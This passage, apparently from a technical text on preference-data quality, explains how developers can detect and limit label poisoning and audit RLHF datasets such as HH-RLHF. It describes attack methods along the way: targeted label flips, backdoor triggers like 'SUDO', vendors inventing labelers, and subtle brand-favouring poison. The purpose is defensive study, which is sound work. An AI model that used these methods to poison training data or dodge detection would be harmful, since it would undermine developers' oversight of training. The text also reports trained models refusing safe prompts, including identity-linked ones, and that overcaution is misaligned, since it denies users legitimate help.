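A developer can make poisoning harder at every stage, from assigning comparisons to annotators to testing the finished model. The earliest measures are the cheapest because they limit the damage without anyone having to recognize a bad label.

### Limits on each labeler

Suppose a project needs 100,000 pairs with one label each, and no labeler may label more than 200 of them (0.2 per cent). Corrupting 1 per cent of the dataset would then take at least five labelers, even if they mislabeled every pair. The project would also need at least 500 labelers, which may be impossible if the work requires rare expertise.

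A cap on volume does little against a narrow attack. In the earlier example, 301 flips reversed the preference on a dangerous topic that had 1,000 pairs. If labelers can pick their own tasks, two of them could label 400 of those pairs and flip the roughly 320 in which the safe answer should win. If the developer assigns pairs at random, each labeler sees only about two pairs on the topic, and an attacker would need about 188 of the 500 labelers to make 301 flips. Random assignment protects much less when labelers write their own prompts, because they choose the topic.

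Overlapping labels help most on clear-cut pairs. Suppose three labelers judge each pair, the majority wins, and five of the 500 labelers collude. At least two of the five will judge the same pair about 0.03 per cent of the time, so they control about 30 results, compared with 1,000 under single labels. Overlap hardly helps on close calls. In pairs like the Paris one, where 77 per cent of careful people prefer the same answer, two honest labelers split about 35 per cent of the time, which lets a dishonest third labeler decide the result. The five would decide about 1 per cent of such pairs, the same share as with single labels.

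These calculations assume that 500 accounts belong to 500 people who act independently. One person with five accounts can get around the cap, and so can a group that coordinates by chat. A corrupt vendor that recruits the labelers, assigns the pairs and delivers the results can get around all of these measures by inventing labelers and giving each one the permitted share. The developer can guard against this by assigning the pairs itself, capping each vendor's share too, and having a second vendor relabel a sample.

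Someone who can edit the finished file can poison the comparisons without the help of any labelers. The developer should therefore make the raw labels read-only and require a second person to approve every script that changes the data. Signatures and hashes reveal edits made after delivery, but they don't show whether an approved script does what its author said it does.

### Filtering the finished data

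Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data. Some methods flagged labels that differed from GPT-4o's. Others used a committee of six public reward models, or trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs whose labels fitted them worst. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or flipped their labels, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

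| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of committee, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

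Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee rejected in HelpSteer2, many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither label is right for such a pair, so flipping it can't help.

The committee's lead is less certain than the table suggests. The scorer was also a reward model, so it may favour the same responses as the committee. When Yeh and Li removed only the pairs that all six models rejected, which should be the safest removals, results on three of the four datasets were worse than with no cleaning. They also tried four removal rates with each of two methods on four datasets, and in four of these eight tests the average score was highest at 10 per cent, although they conclude that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the data works best.

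Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't report detection or false-alarm rates, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. They also tested ordinary noise, not attacks, and poison could get past both kinds of reward-model filter. A reward model trained on poisoned data learns the poison, so it may not flag the poisoned labels. An outside model avoids this problem but flags a label only when it scores the chosen answer below the rejected one. In the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, a clean reward model preferred 65 per cent of the planted answers on the Stanford data, so a filter based on it would have kept most of the poison.

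### Tracing a behavior to particular pairs

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training pair counted slightly more, without retraining the model. The developer first collects a validation set of comparisons with trusted labels. The influence of a pair is then

influence = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the pair's loss)

The gradients show which way each loss pushes the model's parameters, and H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as those parameters change. A positive result means that training on the pair makes the model worse on the validation set.

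Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can detect flipped labels in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favor longer answers in one test and 4.17 per cent to favor flattering answers in another. Given one flipped pair and one untouched pair, influence functions ranked the flipped pair as more suspicious 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery. Other ranking methods did so about 60 per cent of the time.

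A detector that rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean pair 80 per cent of the time can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, and the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer sets the cutoff to remove 5 per cent of the clean pairs, the detector removes 4,950 clean pairs and about 325 poisoned ones, leaving about 675 poisoned pairs in the data.

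People checked the 100 pairs in the original HH-RLHF data whose labels the length test flagged most strongly. They judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call, compared with 13 mislabeled in a random 100. The test finds bad labels much more often than random sampling does, but deleting all the flagged pairs would remove almost as many good labels as bad ones.

The validation set has to show the right behavior. Fifty examples were enough in one test, but when Min and colleagues took the examples from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the ranking fell to 62 per cent. An unknown trigger is harder still, because the method is unlikely to single out the pairs that contain the trigger if the validation set lacks it. Influence functions are therefore most useful after somebody has noticed a strange behavior and can write examples of it. For 100,000 pairs, the preparation took 11.1 hours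 and the influence calculation about a minute and a half.

### Finding the features that a label rewards

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as refusing a harmful request. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used one to find out which features preference labels reward:

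1. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its internal activity.
2. They looked for features that were much more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, or the other way round.
3. GPT-4o rated how closely these features related to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating.
4. They scored each pair by how much more its preferred answer activated the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than its rejected answer did.
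5. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores and trained a new reward model on the rest.

Removing 4 per cent of the pairs, about 4,000, raised the RewardBench safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores on ordinary chat also rose slightly. The gains are modest, given that removing pairs at random moved the smaller model's safety score by up to a point in either direction. Removing more than 4 per cent reduced the gain, probably because it also removed rare but informative borderline cases.

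These results don't include a detection rate, because the researchers cleaned the original data rather than a set with planted poison. They also used the scores to design an attack, flipping the labels of the pairs that contributed most to safety training. Swapping the two answers reverses a pair's score, so the cleaning step should remove these flipped pairs first. But a developer facing a real attack would have to find the features with a reward model trained on the poisoned data, and that training might hide some of them.

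### A loss that expects wrong labels

Instead of removing bad labels, a developer can change the training penalty to allow for them. A well-known example is rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. Let z be the score gap in favor of the answer marked as preferred, and let ℓ(z) = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−z)) be the ordinary DPO penalty. If the developer believes that a share ε of labels are flipped, rDPO uses

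ℓ_r(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. In the Paris pair, the gap is 1.2, and the ordinary penalty is 0.263 for the correct label and 1.463 for the reversed one. With ε at 10 per cent, rDPO changes these penalties to 0.113 and 1.613. If nine labels in ten are correct, the average is 0.9 × 0.113 + 0.1 × 1.613 = 0.263, which equals the ordinary penalty for the correct label.

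rDPO corrects for flipped labels only if every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, independently of the others, and the developer knows ε. If a share s of the labels favors an answer, rDPO trains the model as if the share were (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Suppose ε is 30 per cent. Random flips reduce a true preference of 80 per cent to 62 per cent, and rDPO restores it to 80. But if an attacker has concentrated the flips on one topic, so that 60 per cent of its labels favor the harmful answer, rDPO trains the model as if the share were 75 per cent, which strengthens the attack.

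rDPO is the noise-tolerant method that barely weakened the attack in *PoisonBench*. Fu and colleagues even call it more vulnerable, but their numbers support this only for helpfulness, which fell by 37.7 points, compared with 37.2 for ordinary DPO. The most resistant method was IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between two answers instead of an ever larger one, with an average drop of 22.7 points. But even without the trigger, the helpfulness of the poisoned IPO model differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

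### A guarantee against a limited number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) builds a defence from the researchers' earlier analysis of attacks. In their simplified form of DPO, each flipped label has a fixed effect, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage it could do. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible effects, whether or not anyone has flipped their labels.

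The guarantee holds for every choice of up to K flips among N pairs. If S is the sum of the K largest possible effects and δ is the largest effect among the remaining pairs, the average gradient differs from that of clean training by at most

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first part is the harm from removing good data, and the second is the effect of any flips that remain. If N is 100,000, K is 1,000, each removed pair could have an effect of 0.2, and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.004. The same reasoning gives a limit of S / N, or 0.002, for ordinary DPO with nothing removed. That limit is never higher than the one for Trim-K. The actual harm from removing pairs may be smaller, but calculating it requires clean labels, which the developer doesn't have. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming reduces it.

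It also assumes that K is at least the true number of flips, that training stays within a limited distance of its starting point, and that the attacker only flips labels and doesn't inject new pairs. It doesn't cover training a full language model.

The researchers tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford data and flipped 30 per cent of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. The penalty in the third and fifth rows keeps the model close to its starting point.

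| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips, but under the targeted attack it did nearly four times worse than no defence. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, but under the targeted attack it removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with many good ones, and did worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the penalty.

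Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to pairs that are already easy for the model. It scored 1.066 under the targeted attack, almost as bad as rDPO. Once a model has started to learn from the poisoned pairs, the unpoisoned pairs can become the hard ones, which is a reason to distrust any filter that discards hard pairs.

In a separate test of a smaller attack, with 5 per cent of the labels flipped in each of three datasets, Trim-K with the penalty produced models two to nearly three times as far from the clean model as undefended DPO did, so the defence did more harm than the attack.

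### Searching the trained reward model

After training, a developer can look for small changes to the text that reverse the reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) did this with four reward models, including one deliberately trained on data that was 10 per cent poisoned. When the prompt asked which US state produces the most peaches, the poisoned model preferred the correct answer, California, but it preferred Georgia when the trigger "SUDO" was added to the prompt.

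The study trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary inputs from those in which a trigger had reversed the reward model's preference. On pairs from HH-RLHF, its accuracy was 92.7 per cent with features from a sparse autoencoder, but only 54.3 per cent with the reward model's raw internal activity. If the more accurate version is wrong equally often on both kinds of input and 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, it catches about 9 of the 10 and raises about 730 false alarms. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the right preference in 95.1 per cent of the affected pairs but lost it in 4.4 per cent of the ordinary ones.

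The researchers used examples containing the trigger for both steps, which a developer facing a real attack wouldn't have. The developer could try likely phrases, but even if they knew the trigger was two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion combinations. The search might still succeed, because backdoors sometimes respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger.

An unstable preference isn't proof of poisoning either. Rewording answers or adding a sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe could also reverse preferences in the study's three reward models that had no planted poison.

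### Planting test poison

A developer can test how much these defences catch together by planting harmless poisoned pairs in its own data. For example, someone outside the data team could create 200 pairs in which the prompt contains a nonsense phrase and the preferred answer mentions harmonicas. Some would enter through hired labelers, some at the vendor and some directly in the stored file. With a secret list of the pairs, the developer can count how many each check finds and remove the rest before the real training run. It can then train a small model on a copy of the data that still contains the missed pairs to see whether they were enough to create the backdoor.

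Testing the whole process matters because different defences can catch the same poisoned comparisons. Suppose the vendor's review catches 30 per cent of them and a later filter catches 40 per cent. Together they catch 58 per cent if their successes are independent, but only 40 per cent if the filter finds everything the review does. Even if the checks found all 200 planted pairs, the true detection rate for that kind of poison could still be as low as about 98.5 per cent.

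Nobody seems to have published such a test of a complete labeling process. Min and colleagues came closest when they planted flips, but they tested individual detection methods, not a vendor, its reviewers and a developer working together. A good result would also apply only to poison similar to what was planted. For example, a team that tests itself with nonsense phrases learns little about whether it would catch an attacker who slightly favors one company's products.

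### Honest labels that look like poison

Even combined, these defences cannot rule out an attack in which each pair looks correct on its own. If both answers are good and one mentions a certain brand, an honest labeler may prefer the one with the brand and a clean reward model may score it higher, so there is no wrong label to find. Developers also cannot rule out a few poisoned pairs with a trigger that nobody thinks to test.

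Stricter filtering removes more poisoned labels but also more labels from people who sincerely disagree with the majority. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 labels come from a group that disagrees with everyone else on a fifth of the pairs, and an attacker has planted another 1,000 labels that contradict the majority. A filter that removes the dissenting labels from both sources deletes 2,000 honest labels along with the 1,000 poisoned ones. The group's remaining 8,000 labels all match the majority, so the group would appear to agree with everyone else on every pair.

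Afzali and colleagues weight pairs by a small model's confidence. This has a milder form of the same effect, because the questions that divide people most may influence training least.

An attacker can be just as consistent as a person with an unusual opinion, so asking the labelers again doesn't tell them apart. Comparing a small model trained with the suspicious labels to one trained without them is more informative. If the labels only make answers shorter or more permissive, they may well be sincere. If they change the model's behavior only when one odd phrase appears, a difference of opinion is a much less likely explanation.

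## Auditing a finished dataset and deciding whether to accept it

An audit examines a finished dataset as a whole before a developer decides whether to train on it, because a dataset can pass every check made during collection and still teach a model something nobody intended. Researchers have audited HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, more thoroughly than most datasets, partly because anyone can download it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

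### What auditors found in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has two parts. For the helpful part, labelers asked a chatbot for advice and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the chatbot and marked the more harmful answer. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get a wider range of conversations.

Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 4,200 conversations from the harmless part and classified the answer on record as the better one.

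| Preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Anthropic had explained that labelers only compared two answers, but had not reported how often the preferred answer was itself harmful. The sampling error on the 43.7 per cent figure is about 1.5 percentage points either way. A bigger source of uncertainty is that only one person, an author of the study, judged each conversation.

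*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the unreliable labels in the same dataset to labelers having no way to say that both answers were bad. If both answers explained how to cheat in an exam, the labeler still had to pick one, perhaps at random.

A short program can find pairs with two identical answers or an empty one before anyone pays for a review. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found such pairs in HH-RLHF in *Elephant in the Room*, where they also had GPT-4 relabel each pair four times.

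For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers assigned 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF to seven categories of human values. They agreed closely in a trial on 200 entries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). About 37 per cent of the 6,501 were about seeking information for immediate use and 31 per cent about gaining knowledge, but only 3 per cent concerned justice or the rights of people and animals. Anthropic's division of the dataset into helpful and harmless doesn't provide this breakdown.

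Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these entries and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its results and found 84 per cent of them correct. The classifier put 33.84 per cent of the preferred entries and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones in the knowledge category, and 1.76 per cent of each in the justice category.

These figures describe the topics of the conversations but give almost no information about what the labels reward. The two entries in a pair share everything except the final answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in long conversations it may have stopped before the answers differed. The audit is useful for finding neglected topics. For example, a developer who wants a model to handle questions about human rights would learn that HH-RLHF contains few of them.

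### Describing what the labels reward

To find out what labels reward, an auditor has to compare the two answers in each pair. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

1. They compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
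2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so before paying any labelers, a developer can run them to check that the answers differ in the ways it wants people to judge. The table shows some results for five datasets. Community Alignment is a dataset about values, and "Stanford" is the Reddit dataset described earlier.

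| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
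| Stanford | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Training on Arena votes carries a serious risk, because when one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A developer who mixes these votes with HH-RLHF also combines opposite preferences about refusals, and couldn't detect the conflict from either dataset's size or agreement rate.

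The HH-RLHF result is compatible with the finding that 43.7 per cent of preferred answers in the harmless part were harmful, because labelers can consistently choose the less harmful answer even when both are bad. A reward model can learn something useful from such a pair. But many developers train a model to imitate the preferred answers before they apply DPO, and this would teach it to write harmful text. A dataset can therefore be acceptable for training a reward model but unacceptable for this kind of imitation.

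A readable description can still mislead. The labels in Community Alignment penalize sustainability, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they concluded that it was simply irrelevant to those prompts. The labelers' politics also suggests that the penalty doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since 75 per cent described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a tool that could help, because it shows in which groups of conversations the labels reward or penalize a trait. The tool keeps only effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

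*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read individual pairs and propose principles that would explain the labels, such as "select the more polite output". A program merges similar principles, and the model then applies each remaining one to the data. The method keeps the principles that reproduce the most labels.

On PRISM, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" reproduced 57.7 per cent of the labels to which it applied, though nobody would instruct labelers to choose that way. The method may also reveal that somebody has swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a file. When researchers reversed every label in a test, an AI judge agreed with 34 per cent of the labels by itself and 61 per cent when it followed the extracted principles. An auditor who read those principles would probably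 notice that they favored worse answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds a step in which the model revises an inaccurate principle after seeing the pairs it got wrong.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed list of traits, which makes datasets easier to compare. An AI judge decides which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares these verdicts with the preference labels:

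strength = Cohen's kappa × share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait

Suppose one answer is clearly wordier in 80 per cent of pairs, and labelers prefer the wordier one in 60 per cent of those. With answers in random order, kappa is 0.2 and the strength is 0.16. Wordiness also had a strength of 0.16 in the toolkit's results for a sample of 10,000 Arena votes. Factual correctness scored only 0.11 there, although the AI judge may have missed errors.

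In MultiPref, the preference for wordy answers scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in labels from GPT-4 Turbo. An auditor can use the dataset's records to identify the expert labels, but can't tell from them that replacing the experts with cheaper labelers or an AI judge would strengthen the preference for long answers.

All of these tools find correlations, so they can't prove why a labeler chose an answer, and several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well. They also leave much unexplained. For example, the features in *What's in My Human Feedback?* captured about 67 per cent of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance.

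The tools are poorly suited to finding a rare backdoor. The inverse constitutional method normally discards any principle that applies to less than 10 per cent of the pairs, and a set of 32 features is unlikely to include one for a trigger that appears in only a few hundred pairs.

### How many pairs to check

To estimate an error rate, an auditor draws a random sample and has reliable people label it again without seeing the original labels. If the expected error rate is p and the auditor wants a margin of m either way with 95 per cent confidence, the sample needs about

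n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

pairs. For an error rate of 20 per cent and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 680 pairs. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 680 pairs are enough for a dataset of 100,000 or ten million.

A random sample of 680 pairs can be large enough for the dataset as a whole but too small for some topics within it. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs concern self-harm, the sample will contain about seven of them. To measure the error rate on that topic to within 3 percentage points, the auditor would have to sample it separately and check about 400 of the 1,000 pairs.

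The auditor's new labels can also be wrong. If 20 per cent of the original labels are wrong and the auditor's annotators independently mislabel 10 per cent of pairs, the two sets of labels will differ on 26 per cent of pairs. A larger sample would measure that 26 per cent more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from errors in the original labels. An expert should therefore judge the pairs on which the labels differ, and count matters of taste separately from errors.

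Random samples suit common errors but, as with user votes, can easily miss an attack. If 100 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 0.63

If one pair in 1,000 is poisoned, an auditor would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. The auditor might not recognize it, because a poisoned pair may look like an ordinary difference of opinion. If the auditor would recognize only one poisoned pair in ten, a 95 per cent chance of detecting the attack requires reading nearly 30,000 pairs.

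An auditor looking for attacks should first check the parts of the dataset an attacker could have accessed, such as one vendor's work or a late addition to the file, and phrases that occur almost only in pairs with surprising labels.

### Comparing models trained with and without a suspect part

The small trial run already suggested for suspicious labels can test any part of a dataset by comparing a model trained with that part to one trained without it. Both models must start from the same weights and use the same settings.

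Chehbouni and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF. They trained three older models on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. Each cell shows the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts, followed by its rate on safe ones.

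| Training data | GPT-2 | Pythia | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1.4% / 0.1% | 1.0% / 0.1% |
| Full dataset | 61.2% / 33.7% | 44.2% / 16.0% | 62.5% / 26.0% |
| Without identity terms | 49.2% / 23.2% | 39.3% / 17.2% | 59.3% / 21.4% |

Training on the harmless part made the models refuse far more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. In another test, on safe prompts about particular groups, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of those mentioning African Americans and 20 per cent of those containing the word "older". Removing the identity terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost all groups. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, so the models may have learned to associate such words with danger.

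There is strong evidence that the harmless part caused the refusals and weaker evidence that identity terms did. None of the three versions was a control with the same number of pairs removed at random, so some of the change could come from having less data. The program that counted refusals also looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would have counted some confused answers as refusals.

Movva and colleagues used a trial run to test a repair. They trained a small reward model on Arena votes and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. The model scored 8.9 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After they flipped the 1,000 labels that most clearly penalized a refusal, the score rose to 46.2 per cent, which is still poor for safety, with no clear loss on other subjects.

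Developers can also compare a reward model before and after it learns from a dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with two public reward models, one of which had also trained on HH-RLHF. The model without this training agreed with the labelers on 57 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, and the model with it agreed on 74 per cent. But the model with the extra training got 8 per cent of the pairs wrong that the other got right.

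Both reward models disagreed with the labelers on 18 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labelers on only 34 per cent of these, compared with 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the labelers. The mismatched pairs are again best used as a list for human review, since the models may share a bias.

A developer running its own trial should also train a third model on the dataset with a random set of pairs removed, equal in size to the suspect part. It should repeat each training run, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. Even then, the trial reveals only the behavior the developer tests for, and the suspect pairs may affect a small model differently from the one the developer plans to release.

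### An acceptance file from start to finish

An acceptance file records a developer's intended use for a dataset, the evidence, the gaps, the decision and what would reopen it. The following example is invented. Its thresholds are too, because no accepted standard from 2026 or earlier appears to set numerical limits for preference data. ISO/IEC 5259 offers quality measures, but the organization using them sets the required values.

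**Intended use.** A developer has bought 100,000 English pairs from one vendor to train a reward model for a general chatbot, covering everyday requests, health questions and requests that the chatbot should refuse. Three labelers judged each pair. A subcontractor supplied 8,000 of the pairs.

**Evidence.** The developer first checks the records and the labelers' work.

| Check | Illustrative requirement | Evidence | Result |
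|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Model version, instructions and labeler ID for every pair | No labeler IDs for the subcontractor's 8,000 | Fails for those pairs |
| Lineage | Rerunning the scripts gives the same hash | Hashes match | Passes |
| Share per labeler | At most 0.5% of labels | Highest known share is 0.4% | Passes, except for the subcontractor |
| Undisclosed AI use | Remote labels match a chatbot at most 5 points more often than supervised ones | 74% and 72%, on 500 pairs each | Passes, but weakly |
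| Consistency | Same choice on at least 75% of repeated pairs | 81% | Passes |
| Overlap with tests | No known matches left | 400 everyday pairs match and are removed | Passes after removal |
| Planted test poison | Checks find at least 80% | 164 of 200 found | Passes |

It then has experts relabel 680 pairs from each part. Passing requires the upper end of the estimated error rate to be below 15 per cent.

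| Part | Pairs | Wrong labels in sample | Estimated error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 75,000 | 61 | 7–11% | Accept, minus the 400 removed |
| Health questions | 7,000 | 102 | 12–18% | Accept for limited use |
| Requests to refuse | 10,000 | 150 | 19–25% | Repair |
| Subcontractor's pairs | 8,000 | 68 | 8–12% | Reject |

The average error rate across the four samples, weighted by size, is about 11 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have accepted all the data.

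Doctors find that many labels on health questions favour a clear answer that contains a medical mistake. When they judge clarity alone, they disagree with only 9 per cent of the labels. The developer therefore uses these pairs to train a separate clarity score and gets evidence about medical accuracy from other sources.

For the requests that the chatbot should refuse, both answers are harmful in 238 of the 680 sampled pairs. The developer writes a clearer safety policy, adds a "both are bad" option and has all 10,000 pairs relabeled. At three labels per pair and a dollar or more per label, the relabeling costs at least $30,000. The developer must then draw a new sample, since experts have already corrected the pairs in the old one.

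The subcontractor's labels pass the accuracy test. But a tool that describes what labels reward shows that answers naming one travel company win 81 per cent of the time in the subcontractor's part of the dataset, compared with 52 per cent in the rest. In a trial, the developer asks each small model 1,000 questions about travel.

| Training data | Answers that recommend the company |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 6.0% |
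| Without the subcontractor's 8,000 | 1.2% |
| Without a random 8,000 | 5.7% |

The difference between 6.0 and 1.2 per cent is about three times the margin of error, and repeated runs give similar results. This doesn't prove an attack, because the company may simply have appeared in the better answers. The developer can't tell which explanation is right without labeler IDs, so it rejects that part of the dataset.

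**Gaps.** The comparison with supervised labels has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so it could have missed moderate use of chatbots. The planted poison contained only nonsense phrases. Nobody has ruled out a hundred well-disguised poisoned pairs among the 74,600 that the developer accepted for everyday use. The person who approves the dataset signs below this list so that nobody can later describe the dataset as free of poison.

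**What would reopen the decision.** The developer will look at the dataset again if:

- the vendor reports a breach, or a labeler turns out to have cheated or shared an account
- somebody wants to use the data for another language, purpose or training method
- the file's hash changes
- the developer adopts a new benchmark that may overlap with the data
- the trained model behaves in a way that the tests didn't predict

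If the problem concerns one labeler, the developer can remove that person's labels and repeat only the affected checks.

### Who can do the audit

Three of the four parts in the example needed evidence that isn't in the preference labels, so an auditor's access to such evidence matters as much as their skill.

| Auditor | Usual access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Labelers' identities, session logs, raw labels | Gets paid when the customer accepts the data |
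| Developer's own team | Delivered data, scripts, logs of the answers, computers for trial runs | Colleagues may want to release the model on time |
| Outside auditor under contract | Whatever the contract grants | May want more work from the same client |
| Independent researcher | Published files | Less dependent on the result, but striking findings are easier to publish |

A vendor that checks its own work can mislead a customer without making up any figures. Suppose the true error rate is 17 per cent and the contract allows up to 15 per cent in a sample of 680. A single random sample has about a 9 per cent chance of passing. If the vendor draws five samples and reports only the best, the chance rises to about 38 per cent. The vendor could also have its best labelers correct the sample before anyone else sees it. To prevent both, the customer should choose the sample after delivery and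 have people who don't work for the vendor check it.

An internal team can carry out almost every check in the acceptance file except verifying the vendor's records of who did the work. Its weakness is that it can be overruled, as OpenAI's expert testers were when the company released the GPT-4o update despite their doubts. An internal auditor is more useful if they report to someone other than the head of the training team and can block the use of a dataset.

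Independent researchers produced all the audits described here, but mostly of data that its owners chose to publish. They could count harmful answers in HH-RLHF, but couldn't interview the labelers or inspect their sessions. Their independence also varied. *SEAL* had one author who worked at OpenAI, and *What's in My Human Feedback?* had one who worked at Meta, although that study's experiments and data access were all at the University of California, Berkeley.

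An outside auditor could examine unpublished data on the developer's computers without taking a copy. To check the evidence, the auditor would need to choose their own sample, rerun the filters on the raw labels, and get session logs directly from the vendor instead of relying on the developer's summary. They would also need permission to publish their conclusion if the dataset fails.
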